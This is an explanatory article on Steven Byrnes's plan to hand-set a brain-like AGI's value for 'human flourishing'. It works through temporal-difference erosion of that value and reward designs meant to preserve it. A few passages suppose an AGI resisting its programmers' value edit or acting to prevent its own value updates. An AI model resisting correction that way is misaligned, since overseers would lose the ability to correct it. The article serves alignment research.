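# Changing an AGI's innate reward so that learning supports a value set by hand

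## How a concept's value is set by hand and then unlearned

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn much as the human brain learns over a lifetime. Nobody has built one. The main account of how it might work comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, who expects that someone will eventually work out the brain's learning algorithm or reinvent something close to it. He classes the design as model-based reinforcement learning, in which the program learns from rewards and also builds a model of the world that it uses to plan. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), a review of his year's work, he says the design is more like the programs that learned Atari games and Go in the 2010s than the large language models of the 2020s.

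Such an AGI would act on its own desires, so its designers would need a way to set them. In 2023 Byrnes described a method in which the designers find a concept that the AGI has already learned, such as "human flourishing", and write a very high value for it directly into the part of the system that judges plans. But if the AGI keeps learning from rewards afterwards, its learning algorithm will adjust that value, like any other, to fit the rewards the AGI receives. If none of those rewards has anything to do with human flourishing, the value will shrink until little of it remains.

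### What is learned and what is programmed

Most of what a brain-like AGI knows would sit in its world-model, a huge structure of concepts and expectations that it learns by predicting its sensory input. Programmers write the learning procedure, but the concepts it produces are learned and come without labels. A planner uses the world-model to produce what Byrnes calls thoughts, which include memories, imagined scenes and plans, such as going to the café. Programmers also write the planner's basic code, but experience shapes which thoughts it tends to produce.

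The value function, a learned estimate of how good a thought, plan or situation is, then scores each thought. Byrnes also calls this score valence, a term from psychology. A thought with a high score stays in mind, brings up further thoughts and can start to control behaviour. If the score is low, the system drops the thought and tries another. Someone who thinks of going to the gym and then of going to the café instead is comparing two such scores.

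Programmers write the content of the reward function themselves. Its output, the innate reward, plays the role that pain, hunger and social drives play in people. Byrnes locates the human version of this function around the hypothalamus and brainstem. In an AGI, he writes in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), it would be a slot in the source code where programmers could put whatever they wanted. To show how much the reward function matters, he uses the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of its game. If MuZero's reward function always returns zero, the program will produce random outputs forever.

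In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes two kinds of learning that both run continuously. The first updates the world-model and leaves desires unchanged, as when a person hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The second changes desires in response to reward. A person who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant gains a new desire, while people with depression may find that things they used to enjoy have become unpleasant and stop wanting to do them. This second kind of learning threatens a value that someone has written in by hand.

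The reward function is fixed code, written before the AGI's world-model existed, and the world-model's activity is unlabelled, so the code cannot directly identify what the AGI is thinking about. In Byrnes's account of the brain, a layer of learned predictors called Thought Assessors solves this problem. Each takes the current thought as input and predicts a single signal. When a person thinks "I'm going to eat candy right now", one assessor predicts a sweet taste. Another may have learned that the image of kittens shivering in the rain tends to come before tears. Together, their outputs form a scorecard in a fixed format, which hardwired circuits can use without interpreting the thought.

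Byrnes guesses that the brain has hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. The one that estimates a thought's overall valence is effectively the value function. An AGI's programmers could choose their own assessors, such as ones for "this thought involves me being honest" or "this thought involves human flourishing". Each assessor learns by comparing its output with a training signal that arrives shortly afterwards. An edited assessor keeps learning this way unless the programmers stop it.

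### The plan for "mediocre alignment"

Byrnes introduces his 2023 plan with an analogy. Suppose a teenager's greatest idol announces that the moon is the best thing there is, and the teenager is won over. The teenager will gaze at the moon more often, perhaps collect moon trading cards, volunteer if a space agency wants people for a lunar mission, and be appalled by a villain's plan to blow up the moon. Once the concept of the moon has a high value, thoughts that contain it gain some of that value too, so nobody has to teach these attitudes one at a time.

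A simple model treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its pieces. The thought of a moon poster on the wall then gets part of its value from "moon" and part from "poster". The villain's scheme is harder to explain, because it also contains the moon yet scores badly. Byrnes suspects this is because the thought goes from the moon being there to the moon being gone, and the brain registers the drop, though he is somewhat unsure of the details.

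People call the moon good or bad in itself, although this makes little sense for a concept, as opposed to a plan or a state of the world. Byrnes thinks the ability to attach value to bare concepts is built into the brain's algorithm, and he finds it plausible that AGIs will share it. His plan deliberately uses this ability.

An AGI that has seen a great deal of human language will have learned the concept "human flourishing", because it needs the concept to understand people who use the phrase. The programmers first find the neurons that encode it. A crude way is to have the AGI watch videos and record which neurons become active when somebody speaks the words. That could easily pick out the wrong concept, such as "a person saying 'human flourishing' in a video", so Byrnes would add interpretability work to study when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to. The programmers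 then edit the value function by hand, so that this pattern of activity has an extremely high value that the AGI did not learn from any reward. They might set the value of everything else to zero.

The programmers have to make the edit after the AGI understands the concept but before it is able and willing to resist them. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between those two stages, and suggests that confining the AGI or starting with purely passive training might help.

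"Human flourishing" is only an example of a target. Byrnes prefers it to more philosophical targets because it is a single concept with recognisable instances. He also prefers it, for this purpose, to "I am being helpful", because programmers would have to catch the AGI being sincerely helpful to find the neurons for that concept, and an AGI with bad intentions could behave the same way.

With everything else set to zero, a real AGI would probably neglect to recharge its battery, although one with perfect foresight could reason that a charged battery would eventually serve human flourishing. Useful habits need some value of their own so that the AGI does not have to work out their purpose each time. Byrnes proposes letting the learning algorithm supply that value after the edit, so even this stripped-down plan requires some continued learning of values.

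Byrnes himself called the scheme "mediocre". He offered it as the least bad thing he could suggest if somebody published an algorithm for dangerous brain-like AGI the next day, and he did not claim to know whether it would lead to a good future. At best, he hoped for a future much better than the present. He had doubts partly because the concept is a loose bundle of associations that may stop occurring together as the AGI meets new situations. This problem is called concept extrapolation.

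### What further learning does to the value

The standard way to learn values from rewards is temporal-difference (TD) learning, and Byrnes thinks the brain uses TD learning or something similar. Its basic rule is short:

V(s) becomes V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the current situation, which for a brain-like AGI can be the thought it is having, and V(s) is the value the AGI currently gives s. The reward just received is r, and the next situation is s′, with value V(s′). The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves at each step.

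The TD target, r + γV(s′), is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting the current value gives the TD error, which is the quantity in square brackets. A positive error raises the value, a negative error lowers it, and an error that averages zero leaves it where it is.

The term for what comes next explains how dull but useful activities acquire value. Suppose that writing a to-do list brings no reward but leads to a situation worth 10, and γ is 0.9. The target for writing the list is then 9, and over many repetitions its value climbs towards 9. Byrnes expects the same pattern in the AGI, where habits that serve human flourishing should gain some value from that concept, though less than the concept itself has. He therefore hopes that the concept will remain more valuable than the habits, which depends on the concept keeping its own value.

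To apply the rule to the source's case, suppose that programmers have given the thought of human flourishing a value of 10 and that the learning rate is 0.1. The innate reward does not depend on flourishing, so r is 0. If nothing of value follows the thought, V(s′) is also 0. On the first visit the target is then 0 and the TD error is −10, so the value drops by 1, to 9. It drops to 8.1 on the second visit and 7.29 on the third. After n visits the value is 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is below 5 after seven visits and about 1 after 22.

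Twenty-two visits is few for a thought meant to guide everything the AGI does, and the AGI unlearns the value sooner if it consults the concept more often.

Setting a larger value by hand does not solve the problem either. A value of 100 takes 44 visits to fall to about 1, compared with 22 for a value of 10, so ten times the value only doubles the delay. Slower learning also delays the fall. With α at 0.01, the value takes about 230 visits to fall from 10 to 1. The decline is just as slow at the original learning rate if every thought of flourishing leads straight to another of equal value and γ is 0.9. The first target for a value of 10 is then 9 instead of 0, so the value loses one per cent per visit and again reaches 1 after about 230. As long as γ is below 1 and no reward comes in, the value keeps falling.

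The example is greatly simplified. It gives "human flourishing" a single entry in a table, whereas a brain-like AGI would spread its values over many overlapping concepts, so a correction aimed at one thought would partly affect others. Real rewards also would not be exactly zero. If an AGI earned rewards for pleasing its users, thoughts of human flourishing might sometimes lead to reward, and their value would then settle at whatever level those rewards justified, regardless of the number the programmers chose.

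TD updates can change the value even if the AGI wants to keep it, because they happen automatically after each experience. Byrnes argues that an AGI devoted to human flourishing would not choose to rewrite itself to care about something else, because it would judge that plan by its present values and find it bad. But TD updates don't depend on the AGI's choice. An AGI that understood its own workings might foresee the change and try to prevent it, but that possibility does not make the AGI safe by default.

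Byrnes had discussed this issue in humans when a commenter on the 2023 plan brought up children who love sweets, eat too many and feel sick. On Byrnes's account, the brainstem responds to the overeating with negative reward, the learning algorithm lowers the value of "eating lots of sweets", and the child no longer wants to do it. He had earlier drawn this process as a "desire-editing demon" that keeps altering what a person wants and that people cannot get rid of. He told the commenter that he had deliberately designed the AGI scenario to have more or less no such process, apart from the one edit that gives human flourishing its value, and that this made it a very non-human plan.

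Byrnes's plan takes erosion into account, but erosion becomes a problem once an AGI has to keep revising its desires. There are reasons to think a useful AGI would have to do so to some degree, including the need to learn the worth of charged batteries and to-do lists. In Byrnes's restatement of the plan in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, the programmers either switch off the updating of desires or, more realistically, patch it so that the chosen desire can never fade. He adds that he has become more pessimistic about the approach since 2023. By the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, his main complaint was that it seems to conflict with continuous learning and with the changes in circumstances and concepts that learning brings.

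Byrnes also writes, in the 2026 revision of his series, that programmers can choose the environment in which such an AGI grows up, but that after a long time in the real world its habits of thought will depend on its reward function and on the world, and hardly at all on that early environment. A number written once into the value function looks like part of the AGI's upbringing, so its influence would probably fade too. By mid-2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he was calling the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point", and he was much more pessimistic about editing desires directly than about starting from human social drives.

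He is not confident about rewards either, and thinks both approaches have severe problems. But he sees them as two points on one spectrum, so they could be combined. Programmers could still choose the concept and set its value by hand, then change the innate reward to match. If a process that edits desires must keep running, can they change the reward so that this process supports the value they set?

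## Which reward functions would keep the value in place

They can, at least on paper, and the reward they need follows from the TD rule. Setting the TD error to zero and solving for the reward gives:

r(s, s′) = V(s) − γV(s′)

V is the full list of values that the programmers want to keep, including the one they set by hand for "human flourishing". The value-preserving reward depends on the state s that the AGI leaves and the state s′ that it enters. It makes the TD error zero after each step, whatever the AGI does, so the learning algorithm leaves V unchanged.

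But keeping the value stable does not guarantee that it will guide the AGI's behaviour, which the programmers also want. In the simplest learning programs, for which researchers have proofs, the value-preserving reward keeps the value at 10 but removes its effect on what the program does. Rewarding the AGI whenever the concept is active does affect behaviour, but the value then changes as the AGI's habits change. If the programmers can also decide the value of everything else, there is always a reward that keeps the value stable and lets it guide behaviour.

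### The value-preserving reward in numbers

Suppose the AGI is always in one of two states. In the concept state, the thought of human flourishing is active and has a hand-set value of 10. In the ordinary state, the AGI is thinking about something else and the value is 0. With γ at 0.9, the formula gives four rewards:

| Step | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to ordinary | 0 − 0.9 × 0 | 0 |
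| Ordinary to concept | 0 − 0.9 × 10 | −9 |
| Concept to concept | 10 − 0.9 × 10 | 1 |
| Concept to ordinary | 10 − 0.9 × 0 | 10 |

These rewards look backwards because they offset changes in value. The AGI loses 9 when it starts thinking about flourishing and gains 10 when it stops. Entering the concept state takes the AGI to a value of 10, or 9 after discounting, and without the reward of -9 the learning algorithm would credit the ordinary state with that gain. Leaving takes the AGI from a value of 10 to 0. In the earlier example, that drop eroded the hand-set value, but here the reward of 10 makes up for it.

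The same cancellation affects the AGI's total reward. Reinforcement learning programs try to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by γ once for every step of delay. Over n steps, the return from the value-preserving reward is:

[V(s₀) − γV(s₁)] + γ[V(s₁) − γV(s₂)] + … = V(s₀) − γⁿV(sₙ)

Every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The last term shrinks towards zero as n grows. That leaves V(s₀), the value of the AGI's starting state.

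For example, an AGI that starts in the ordinary state, thinks about flourishing for two steps and then stops will receive −9, 1 and 10. After discounting, these add up to −9 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 0, the same total it would get by never thinking about flourishing. If it starts in the concept state, it gets 10 by leaving at once, and staying forever also gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From either starting state, no policy (a rule for choosing what to do) earns more than any other. An AGI that cared only about maximising this reward would have no reason to promote flourishing or to avoid harming it.

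The programmers would probably keep the old innate reward as well, because the AGI still has to charge its battery. The TD errors then no longer start at zero, and each value settles at the hand-set value plus the value it would have had under the old reward alone. This follows from a general result that holds for every policy, given by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Suppose thoughts of flourishing have a hand-set value of 10. If they sometimes lead to pleased users, so that the old reward alone would give them a value of 3, they will settle at 13. If they mostly distract the AGI from charging, so that the old reward alone would give them a value of −3, they will settle at 7.

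Skalse and colleagues also show that each action's advantage stays the same. The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. So with both rewards in place, the AGI would prefer the same actions as under the old reward alone.

### The same formula in reward shaping

Reinforcement learning researchers already use this formula, which they call potential-based shaping, to speed up training. Programs learn slowly when rewards are rare, so programmers often add small rewards for signs of progress, but these can mislead the program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a soccer-playing program that earns extra reward for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win.

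In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a type of extra reward that avoids this problem. The programmer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ(s), and adds the following reward to each step:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains extra reward by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses it on the way back, so it gains nothing overall by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any policy that is best with the extra reward is also best without it. The value-preserving reward is the case in which each state's potential is the negative of its hand-set value.

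Müller and Kudenko (2025) report in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. They add that no other kind of extra reward is sure to preserve the best policy unless the programmer makes assumptions about the original rewards and the environment. Engineers like this guarantee because they want faster training with the same end result. But it makes potential-based rewards unsuitable for programmers who want to change the end result so that an AGI cares about flourishing.

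An experiment with a simulated runner illustrates the guarantee. In *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data*, Malysheva, Kudenko and Shpilman (2020) trained a two-legged figure to run, using the positions of a person's knees and feet in a video to define the potential. After 12 hours of training, the figure ran twice as fast as one trained without the video. When a slow simulated runner replaced the person, the figure's performance after 20 hours was still more than double that runner's.

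A program learning to make a figure run benefits when the influence of a bad example fades. The influence of a good example on an AGI could fade in the same way if the AGI's old reward favoured something else. The analogy is loose because the figure had a single task and a reward based mainly on distance, and nobody was trying to give it a lasting goal.

### Two changes that cancel out

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proved that two learners are equivalent during learning. Both use Q-learning, a TD method that stores a separate value, Q(s, a), for taking each action a in each state s. The first receives a shaping reward based on a potential Φ. The second receives no shaping reward, but its programmers add Φ(s) to its starting value for every action in state s.

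If the two learners have the same experiences, they make identical updates. The potentials enter the first learner's TD error through its rewards and the second's through its values, but the two errors are equal. The second learner's action values are higher than the first's by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. A learner that chooses by comparing the available actions will therefore behave the same way in either case.

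Suppose the programmers raise the action values in each state by V(s). By Wiewiora's theorem, this affects behaviour in the same way as leaving the values alone and adding a shaping reward of γV(s′) − V(s). If the programmers also add the value-preserving reward, V(s) − γV(s′), the two rewards sum to zero, so the AGI behaves as if they had changed neither the values nor the reward. Wiewiora does not discuss values that are set by hand and then protected with a reward, so this conclusion is an inference from the theorem.

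In a small example of this, the AGI in the concept state can either keep thinking about flourishing or charge its battery, which earns 2 from the old reward and leads to the ordinary state. The learning rate is 0.1.

- Without any changes, both actions start at 0. When the AGI charges its battery, the TD target is 2, the error is 2 and the value of charging rises to 0.2.
- With the hand-set value and the value-preserving reward, both actions start at 10. Charging now earns 2 + 10 = 12, so the error is again 2 and the value of charging rises to 10.2.
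- With the hand-set value alone, both actions start at 10 but charging earns only 2. The error is −8, and the value of charging falls to 9.2.

In the first two cases charging is ahead by 0.2, so the AGI will make the same choice. In the third it will keep thinking about flourishing, at least until the hand-set value erodes. For this kind of learner, the remedy is worse than doing nothing about erosion, because it removes even the temporary influence the hand-set value would have had.

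Starting values do not change which policy is best, but they can determine what an agent does for a long time before it finds that policy. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid with an ideal potential as its guide. The agent quickly learned a good route when all its action values started at 0, but it had still not settled on one after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1.

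### Which agents the proof covers

The proof applies only to agents that choose by comparing the actions available in their current state. Wiewiora points out that almost all reinforcement learning policies do this, whether they always take the highest-valued action, take it except for occasional random choices, or choose higher-valued actions more often. Malysheva and colleagues state the same condition for all the later proofs about potential-based shaping.

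A brain-like AGI may not meet this condition, because its value function scores each thought by itself. An agent that ranks thoughts by value alone would choose flourishing, which has a value of 10, over an ordinary thought, which has a value of 0. If the agent compared actions instead, it would also count the reward of −9 for entering the concept state. Turning to flourishing would then be worth −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as ignoring it, so the agent would have no preference.

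For the agent that ranks thoughts by value alone, the value-preserving reward could do what the programmers want. The AGI would keep returning to thoughts about flourishing, lose 9 each time and never learn to stop, because the TD error would always be zero. It is unclear whether a real brain-like AGI would remain this simple. Its planner would also learn from experience which thoughts to produce, and if TD errors drive that learning, the planner would learn nothing about flourishing from errors of zero. An AGI that understood its own reward function could also foresee the loss of 9 and count it against any plan that involved thinking about flourishing.

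Wiewiora's theorem also assumes that the learner keeps a separate entry for each state, as in a table. Wiewiora left open the case of a continuous range of states, and suggested that shaping might then offer something that starting values do not. A brain-like AGI would store its values in a network in which related concepts overlap. If the programmers raise the value of "human flourishing" to 10, the value of "health" might rise to 4 as a side effect. A reward calculated as if "health" were still worth 0 would gradually lower it again, and because the two concepts share connections, this could lower "human flourishing" too. To avoid this, the programmers would have to calculate the reward from the whole value function as it stands after the edit.

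The reward code would also have to use a frozen copy of the value function. If it reads the AGI's current values instead, V(s) and γV(s′) cancel out of the TD error, leaving only the old reward. Without an old reward, no value would change again, so the AGI could not learn that to-do lists and charged batteries are useful. If the old reward for some state is always 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, that state's value rises by 0.1 on every visit without limit.

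In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use the agent's current values, multiplied by a constant η, as the shaping potential. They prove that learning converges if η is above −1 and below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.05 when γ is 0.9. A value-preserving reward based on current values has η = −1, just outside this range. In their tabular tests, the learned values diverged near the limits of the range, and in their neural network tests, negative values of η made performance worse.

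A frozen copy will go out of date as the AGI learns concepts that did not exist when the copy was made. The programmers could replace the copy from time to time, but this would not give the hand-set value any more influence on an agent that compares actions. Müller and Kudenko report that a potential that changes over time still leaves the best policy unchanged, though such a potential is no longer equivalent to a set of starting values.

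Two smaller details, the discount factor and the end of a training run, could also upset the calculation. The formula must use the same discount factor as the AGI's learning algorithm. If the programmers use 0.9 and the AGI uses 0.95, an AGI that stays in the concept state still receives 1 per step, but the concept's value climbs to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If a run stops while the AGI is thinking about flourishing, the AGI never collects the 10 for leaving the concept state, so it does better by thinking about something else as the end approaches. Müller and Kudenko explain that the potential must be zero in the final state to prevent this, even when the programmers cut the run off after a fixed number of steps.

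### Paying the AGI while the concept is active

A more natural idea is to give the AGI a fixed reward, k, on every step while the concept is active. We can call this a concept-reading reward. The reward code needs to detect the concept, and could use a Thought Assessor to do so.

To find the right k, suppose that the concept stays active from one step to the next with probability p, and that once it has become inactive it does not return. The value of the concept state is then the reward for this step plus the discounted value of still being there on the next:

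V = k + γpV, so V = k/(1 − γp)

If γ is 0.9 and p is 0.8, the denominator is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, so a reward of 2.8 per step will hold the value at 10.

This is also the average that the value-preserving reward would give in the concept state. With p at 0.8, the AGI would receive 1 for staying four times out of five and 10 for leaving the fifth time, an average of 0.8 + 2 = 2.8. But the concept-reading reward doesn't subtract 9 for entering the concept state or add anything extra for leaving it. An AGI that compares actions therefore has a reason to start thinking about flourishing and to continue.

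That reason also changes p. Staying in the concept state brings another 2.8 on the next step, while leaving brings nothing further, so the AGI will learn to keep the concept active for longer. If it learns to keep the concept active all the time, p becomes 1 and the value rises to 2.8/0.1 = 28. The table shows how far the value moves if the programmers leave k at 2.8, and what k they would need to keep the value at 10.

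| Probability that the concept stays active (p) | Value if k stays at 2.8 | k needed for a value of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 14.7 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 28 | 1 |

A rise in the value is less worrying than erosion, but it can upset the balance between the AGI's goals. Suppose the programmers want a low-battery warning to be worth 20, so that the AGI will stop what it is doing and recharge. The warning outweighs flourishing when flourishing is worth 10, but not once that value has risen to 28.

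The drift is much greater for an AGI that gives more weight to the future. With γ at 0.99 and p at 0.8, a k of 2.08 holds the value at 10. If p then rises to 1, the value rises to 208. A long-term planner would need a discount factor close to 1, so small changes in its habits could change the value a lot.

The formula also becomes less accurate if the concept can return. Suppose that in the ordinary state there is a one in ten chance on each step that the AGI will think about flourishing again. With γ at 0.9, p at 0.8 and k at 2.8, the concept's value settles at about 14.4, and the ordinary state's value settles at about 6.8 because that state often leads back to the concept. Some of this added value is useful, since Byrnes wants habits that serve flourishing to gain value from it. But the programmers can no longer choose k from the concept state alone.

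One response is to measure p during training and reduce k as p rises. Another is to set k to 1 from the start, on the assumption that the AGI will eventually keep the concept active all the time. With p still at 0.8, the value would first drop to about 3.6, then rise towards 10 as the habit formed. The concept would be at its weakest early in training, when other rewards could most easily teach the AGI to ignore it. If other needs kept interrupting the AGI, p would never reach 1 and the value would settle below 10.

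### Fitting a reward to a complete set of values

The value-preserving reward has so little effect because it starts from the values of states, which do not indicate which action is better. If the programmers choose a value for every action in every state, they can calculate a reward that keeps those values in place and also makes the AGI prefer the actions they want. The formula is the inverse Bellman equation:

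r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[max Q(s′, a′)]

The last part is the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. This version of the Bellman equation calculates the reward from the chosen values, instead of finding the value of each action from the rewards as the ordinary version does. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical study of how rewards shape the behaviour of language models, gives a short proof that an ideal learner given this reward would end up with the chosen values. Those values solve the ordinary Bellman equation for the calculated reward, and the equation has only one solution for any given reward.

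In the two-state example, the programmers might make turning to flourishing worth 9 and ignoring it worth 2, then make staying with it worth 10 and leaving worth 4. With γ at 0.9, the formula gives these rewards:

| Action | Chosen value | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to flourishing | 9 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 2 | 2 − 0.9 × 9 | −6.1 |
| Stay with it | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 | 1 |
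| Leave it | 4 | 4 − 0.9 × 9 | −4.1 |

The AGI now does best by turning to flourishing and staying with it, and the value of the concept state remains at 10. But this reward fits only one environment, because the calculation depends on where each action leads. If the AGI's attempts to turn to flourishing start to succeed only half the time, the value of trying will fall from 9 to about 8.2. The value-preserving reward doesn't have this weakness, since it depends on the state the AGI actually reaches.

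The larger problem is that the programmers must supply the complete set of values. They can infer very little about the reward from knowing that flourishing should be worth 10. Each row of the next table describes a reward that makes the concept state worth 10 to an AGI that acts as well as possible. Remaining in the ordinary state always gives a reward of 0.

| Enter the concept state | Stay in it | Leave it | What the AGI does |
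|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Enters and stays |
| −9 | 1 | 10 | Has no preference |
| −20 | 1 | 0 | Never enters |

In the last row, the AGI values thoughts of flourishing at 10 once it is having them, but it does better by never starting. The ordinary state is worth 9 in the first row and 0 in the other two. If an AGI can move directly from an ordinary thought to flourishing, and flourishing is worth 10, the ordinary thought should be worth at least 9 unless the reward function penalizes the move. So if the programmers set everything else to zero, as Byrnes suggests they might, the reward function has to include that penalty to keep the ordinary thought at zero. Such a reward function would also stop useful habits from gaining value after the edit.

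Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a more general result about what values leave undecided. They study the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Their agents receive a bonus for keeping their choices varied, so they take every available action at least some of the time. For any such policy and any list of state values, they prove, there is exactly one reward that produces both:

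f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the bonus for variety. The last two terms are the value-preserving reward, averaged over the possible next states. Only the first term depends on π, so programmers can choose the values and the agent's behaviour independently.

In the two-state example, suppose λ is 1 and the programmers want the AGI to turn from ordinary thoughts to flourishing nine times out of ten. The reward for doing so is log 0.9 − 9, or about −9.1, and the reward for ignoring flourishing is log 0.1, or about −2.3. The AGI usually accepts the larger immediate loss because it leads to a state worth 10. If the programmers wanted the AGI to ignore flourishing nine times out of ten, they could swap the two logarithms without changing any value.

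Cao and colleagues explain the result by counting. With 1,000 states and 10 actions in each, a reward function has 10,000 numbers. The policy supplies only 9,000 of them, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the values of the states supply the other 1,000. Setting the value of one concept by hand would supply one of those 1,000 numbers and none of the 9,000. The difficulty remains for a real AGI, which would have far too many possible thoughts to list. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, and finds that behaviour still cannot rule out potential-based changes to the reward.

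Skalse and colleagues prove that a complete set of action values determines the average reward for every action in every state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the programmers know only the advantages, the reward can still vary by potential-based changes.

The programmers could instead try to infer the reward from examples of good behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that they can recover it, up to a constant, by observing two agents that share the same reward but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. Observing one agent in one environment is not enough. *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method for imitating experts, learns action values from demonstrations and converts them into a reward. But *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the method does not find a unique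 reward without an extra assumption, such as fixing the reward of one action in advance.

A language model already has a complete set of numbers, its scores for possible next tokens (pieces of text). *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes work by Li and colleagues that treats these scores as action values and calculates a reward from them with a version of the inverse Bellman equation. Their proof assumes that the people who wrote the training text were close to ideal experts. A brain-like AGI would also have a full set of learned values, which its programmers could use for everything except flourishing. But those values would come from the old innate reward, so a reward calculated from them would preserve whatever the old one had taught the AGI to want.

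## The case for a reward that reads the learned concept

If the reward reads a learned concept, the programmers don't have to choose a value for everything. They reward the AGI while one concept is active, so they only need fixed code that can detect that concept. Byrnes has described a way to build such a detector, and the main argument for using one comes from his account of what a desire is.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), an essay on compassion, he defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and so has come to seem good in itself. His own desires include world peace and a nap. By reward he means a signal in the brain, so cheese is not a reward, though eating it will probably cause several reward signals in a hungry mouse. He argues that a desire lasts only if it captures a real and persistent pattern in these signals, because the brain promptly unlearns a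 desire that fails to predict reward.

A hand-set value for "human flourishing" has no pattern of rewards to support it. The programmers could stop the learning algorithm from correcting the value, as Byrnes proposed in 2023, or they could reward the AGI for thoughts of human flourishing. Those rewards would support the value, so the learning algorithm could keep running, though the value's exact level would still depend on the AGI's habits.

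A reader of Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI pointed out that a simple circuit in the brainstem can detect that a person is eating sugar and send a reward, but nobody knows how to design one that detects an increase in human flourishing. Byrnes's answer is to let the reward function read a Thought Assessor, one of the learned predictors that score the current thought.

### The hidden spider

Evolution can give an animal a circuit that detects a big spider in view, since simple patterns of shape and movement are enough, but not one that detects a spider nearby but out of sight. A person may have good reason to believe there is a spider behind the sofa, but that belief consists of learned concepts, which are unlabeled. The animal would benefit from avoiding both spiders, but its reward function can detect only the visible one.

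Suppose that seeing a spider brings a reward of −10. The thought of a hidden spider resembles the sight of a visible one, so the value function might at first give it a value of −6. But the thought itself brings no reward. If nothing good or bad follows it, its value fades as an unsupported hand-set value does. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value is about −0.6 after 22 such thoughts. The person has learned that hidden spiders are harmless and that closing their eyes makes a visible spider less unpleasant.

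Some fear would survive, because hidden spiders sometimes come out. If one thought in ten leads to a sighting with a value of −10, and γ is 0.9, the value settles at −0.9, still a small fraction of the original −6.

An added predictor can learn from past sightings which thoughts go with spiders. The thought of a hidden spider activates it too, because the concepts overlap, and its output triggers a real negative reward of, say, −6. The TD target is then −6, so the error is zero and the fear stays. Byrnes calls this "generalization upstream of the reward signals". Without the predictor, all the generalization happens downstream, in the value function, where later rewards of zero can undo it.

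A hand-set value for human flourishing is in the same position as the fear of a hidden spider, except that it is positive instead of negative. A predictor that responds to thoughts of flourishing and triggers a reward would maintain the value.

Byrnes thinks people get rewards of this kind all the time. Someone may be puzzled by a remark, realise an hour later that it was a compliment, and feel pleased, although nothing has happened except a thought. People also feel bad when they learn that a friend is suffering far away. Most reward functions in the AI literature include nothing like this.

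But the predictor is learned. If it received a correction each time someone thought of a hidden spider without seeing one, it would learn to distinguish thinking of a spider from seeing one. The reward would then fade, and later the fear. Upstream generalization therefore works only if something limits what the predictor learns.

### Freezing the detector

The simplest limit for an AGI is to stop the predictor from learning altogether. Byrnes describes this option in the part of his series on "Controlled AGI", his term for an AGI whose designers choose a motivation and then try to install it.

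The AGI first watches many YouTube videos. People label them second by second, marking good examples of human flourishing and moments when somebody says "human flourishing". The labels train a Thought Assessor. Byrnes expects this assessor to become linked most strongly to the AGI's concept of human flourishing, and more weakly to related concepts such as happiness, love and wisdom. The programmers then turn off the labelled videos and freeze the assessor by setting its error signal to zero. From then on, the reward code rewards each thought in proportion to the assessor's output.

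Freezing the assessor lets the rest of the AGI keep learning. The world-model can take in new facts, and the value function can learn that charged batteries and to-do lists help people to flourish. In the 2023 plan, the programmers had to restrict the value function itself. They could still set a high value for flourishing by hand at the start, so that the AGI would not have to learn it from rewards.

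Byrnes also wants the assessor to score plans by their expected results. A plan to ruin millions of lives involves the concept of human flourishing, so a detector for the concept alone might reward it. An assessor for "this plan will lead to human flourishing" should give it a low score. The assessor would have to learn that difference from its labels. Spoken words alone would not be adequate labels, since people also say "human flourishing" when complaining that there is too little of it.

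He called the procedure a "lousy way" to do the job, but said it had a more than zero chance of working with much more thought. He finds it plausible that programmers could use it to make an AGI want human flourishing, but has larger doubts about what a powerful AGI with that desire would do. He is also unsure about the freeze, because the AGI may have to return to labelled videos from time to time so that the assessor can keep up with its growing world-model.

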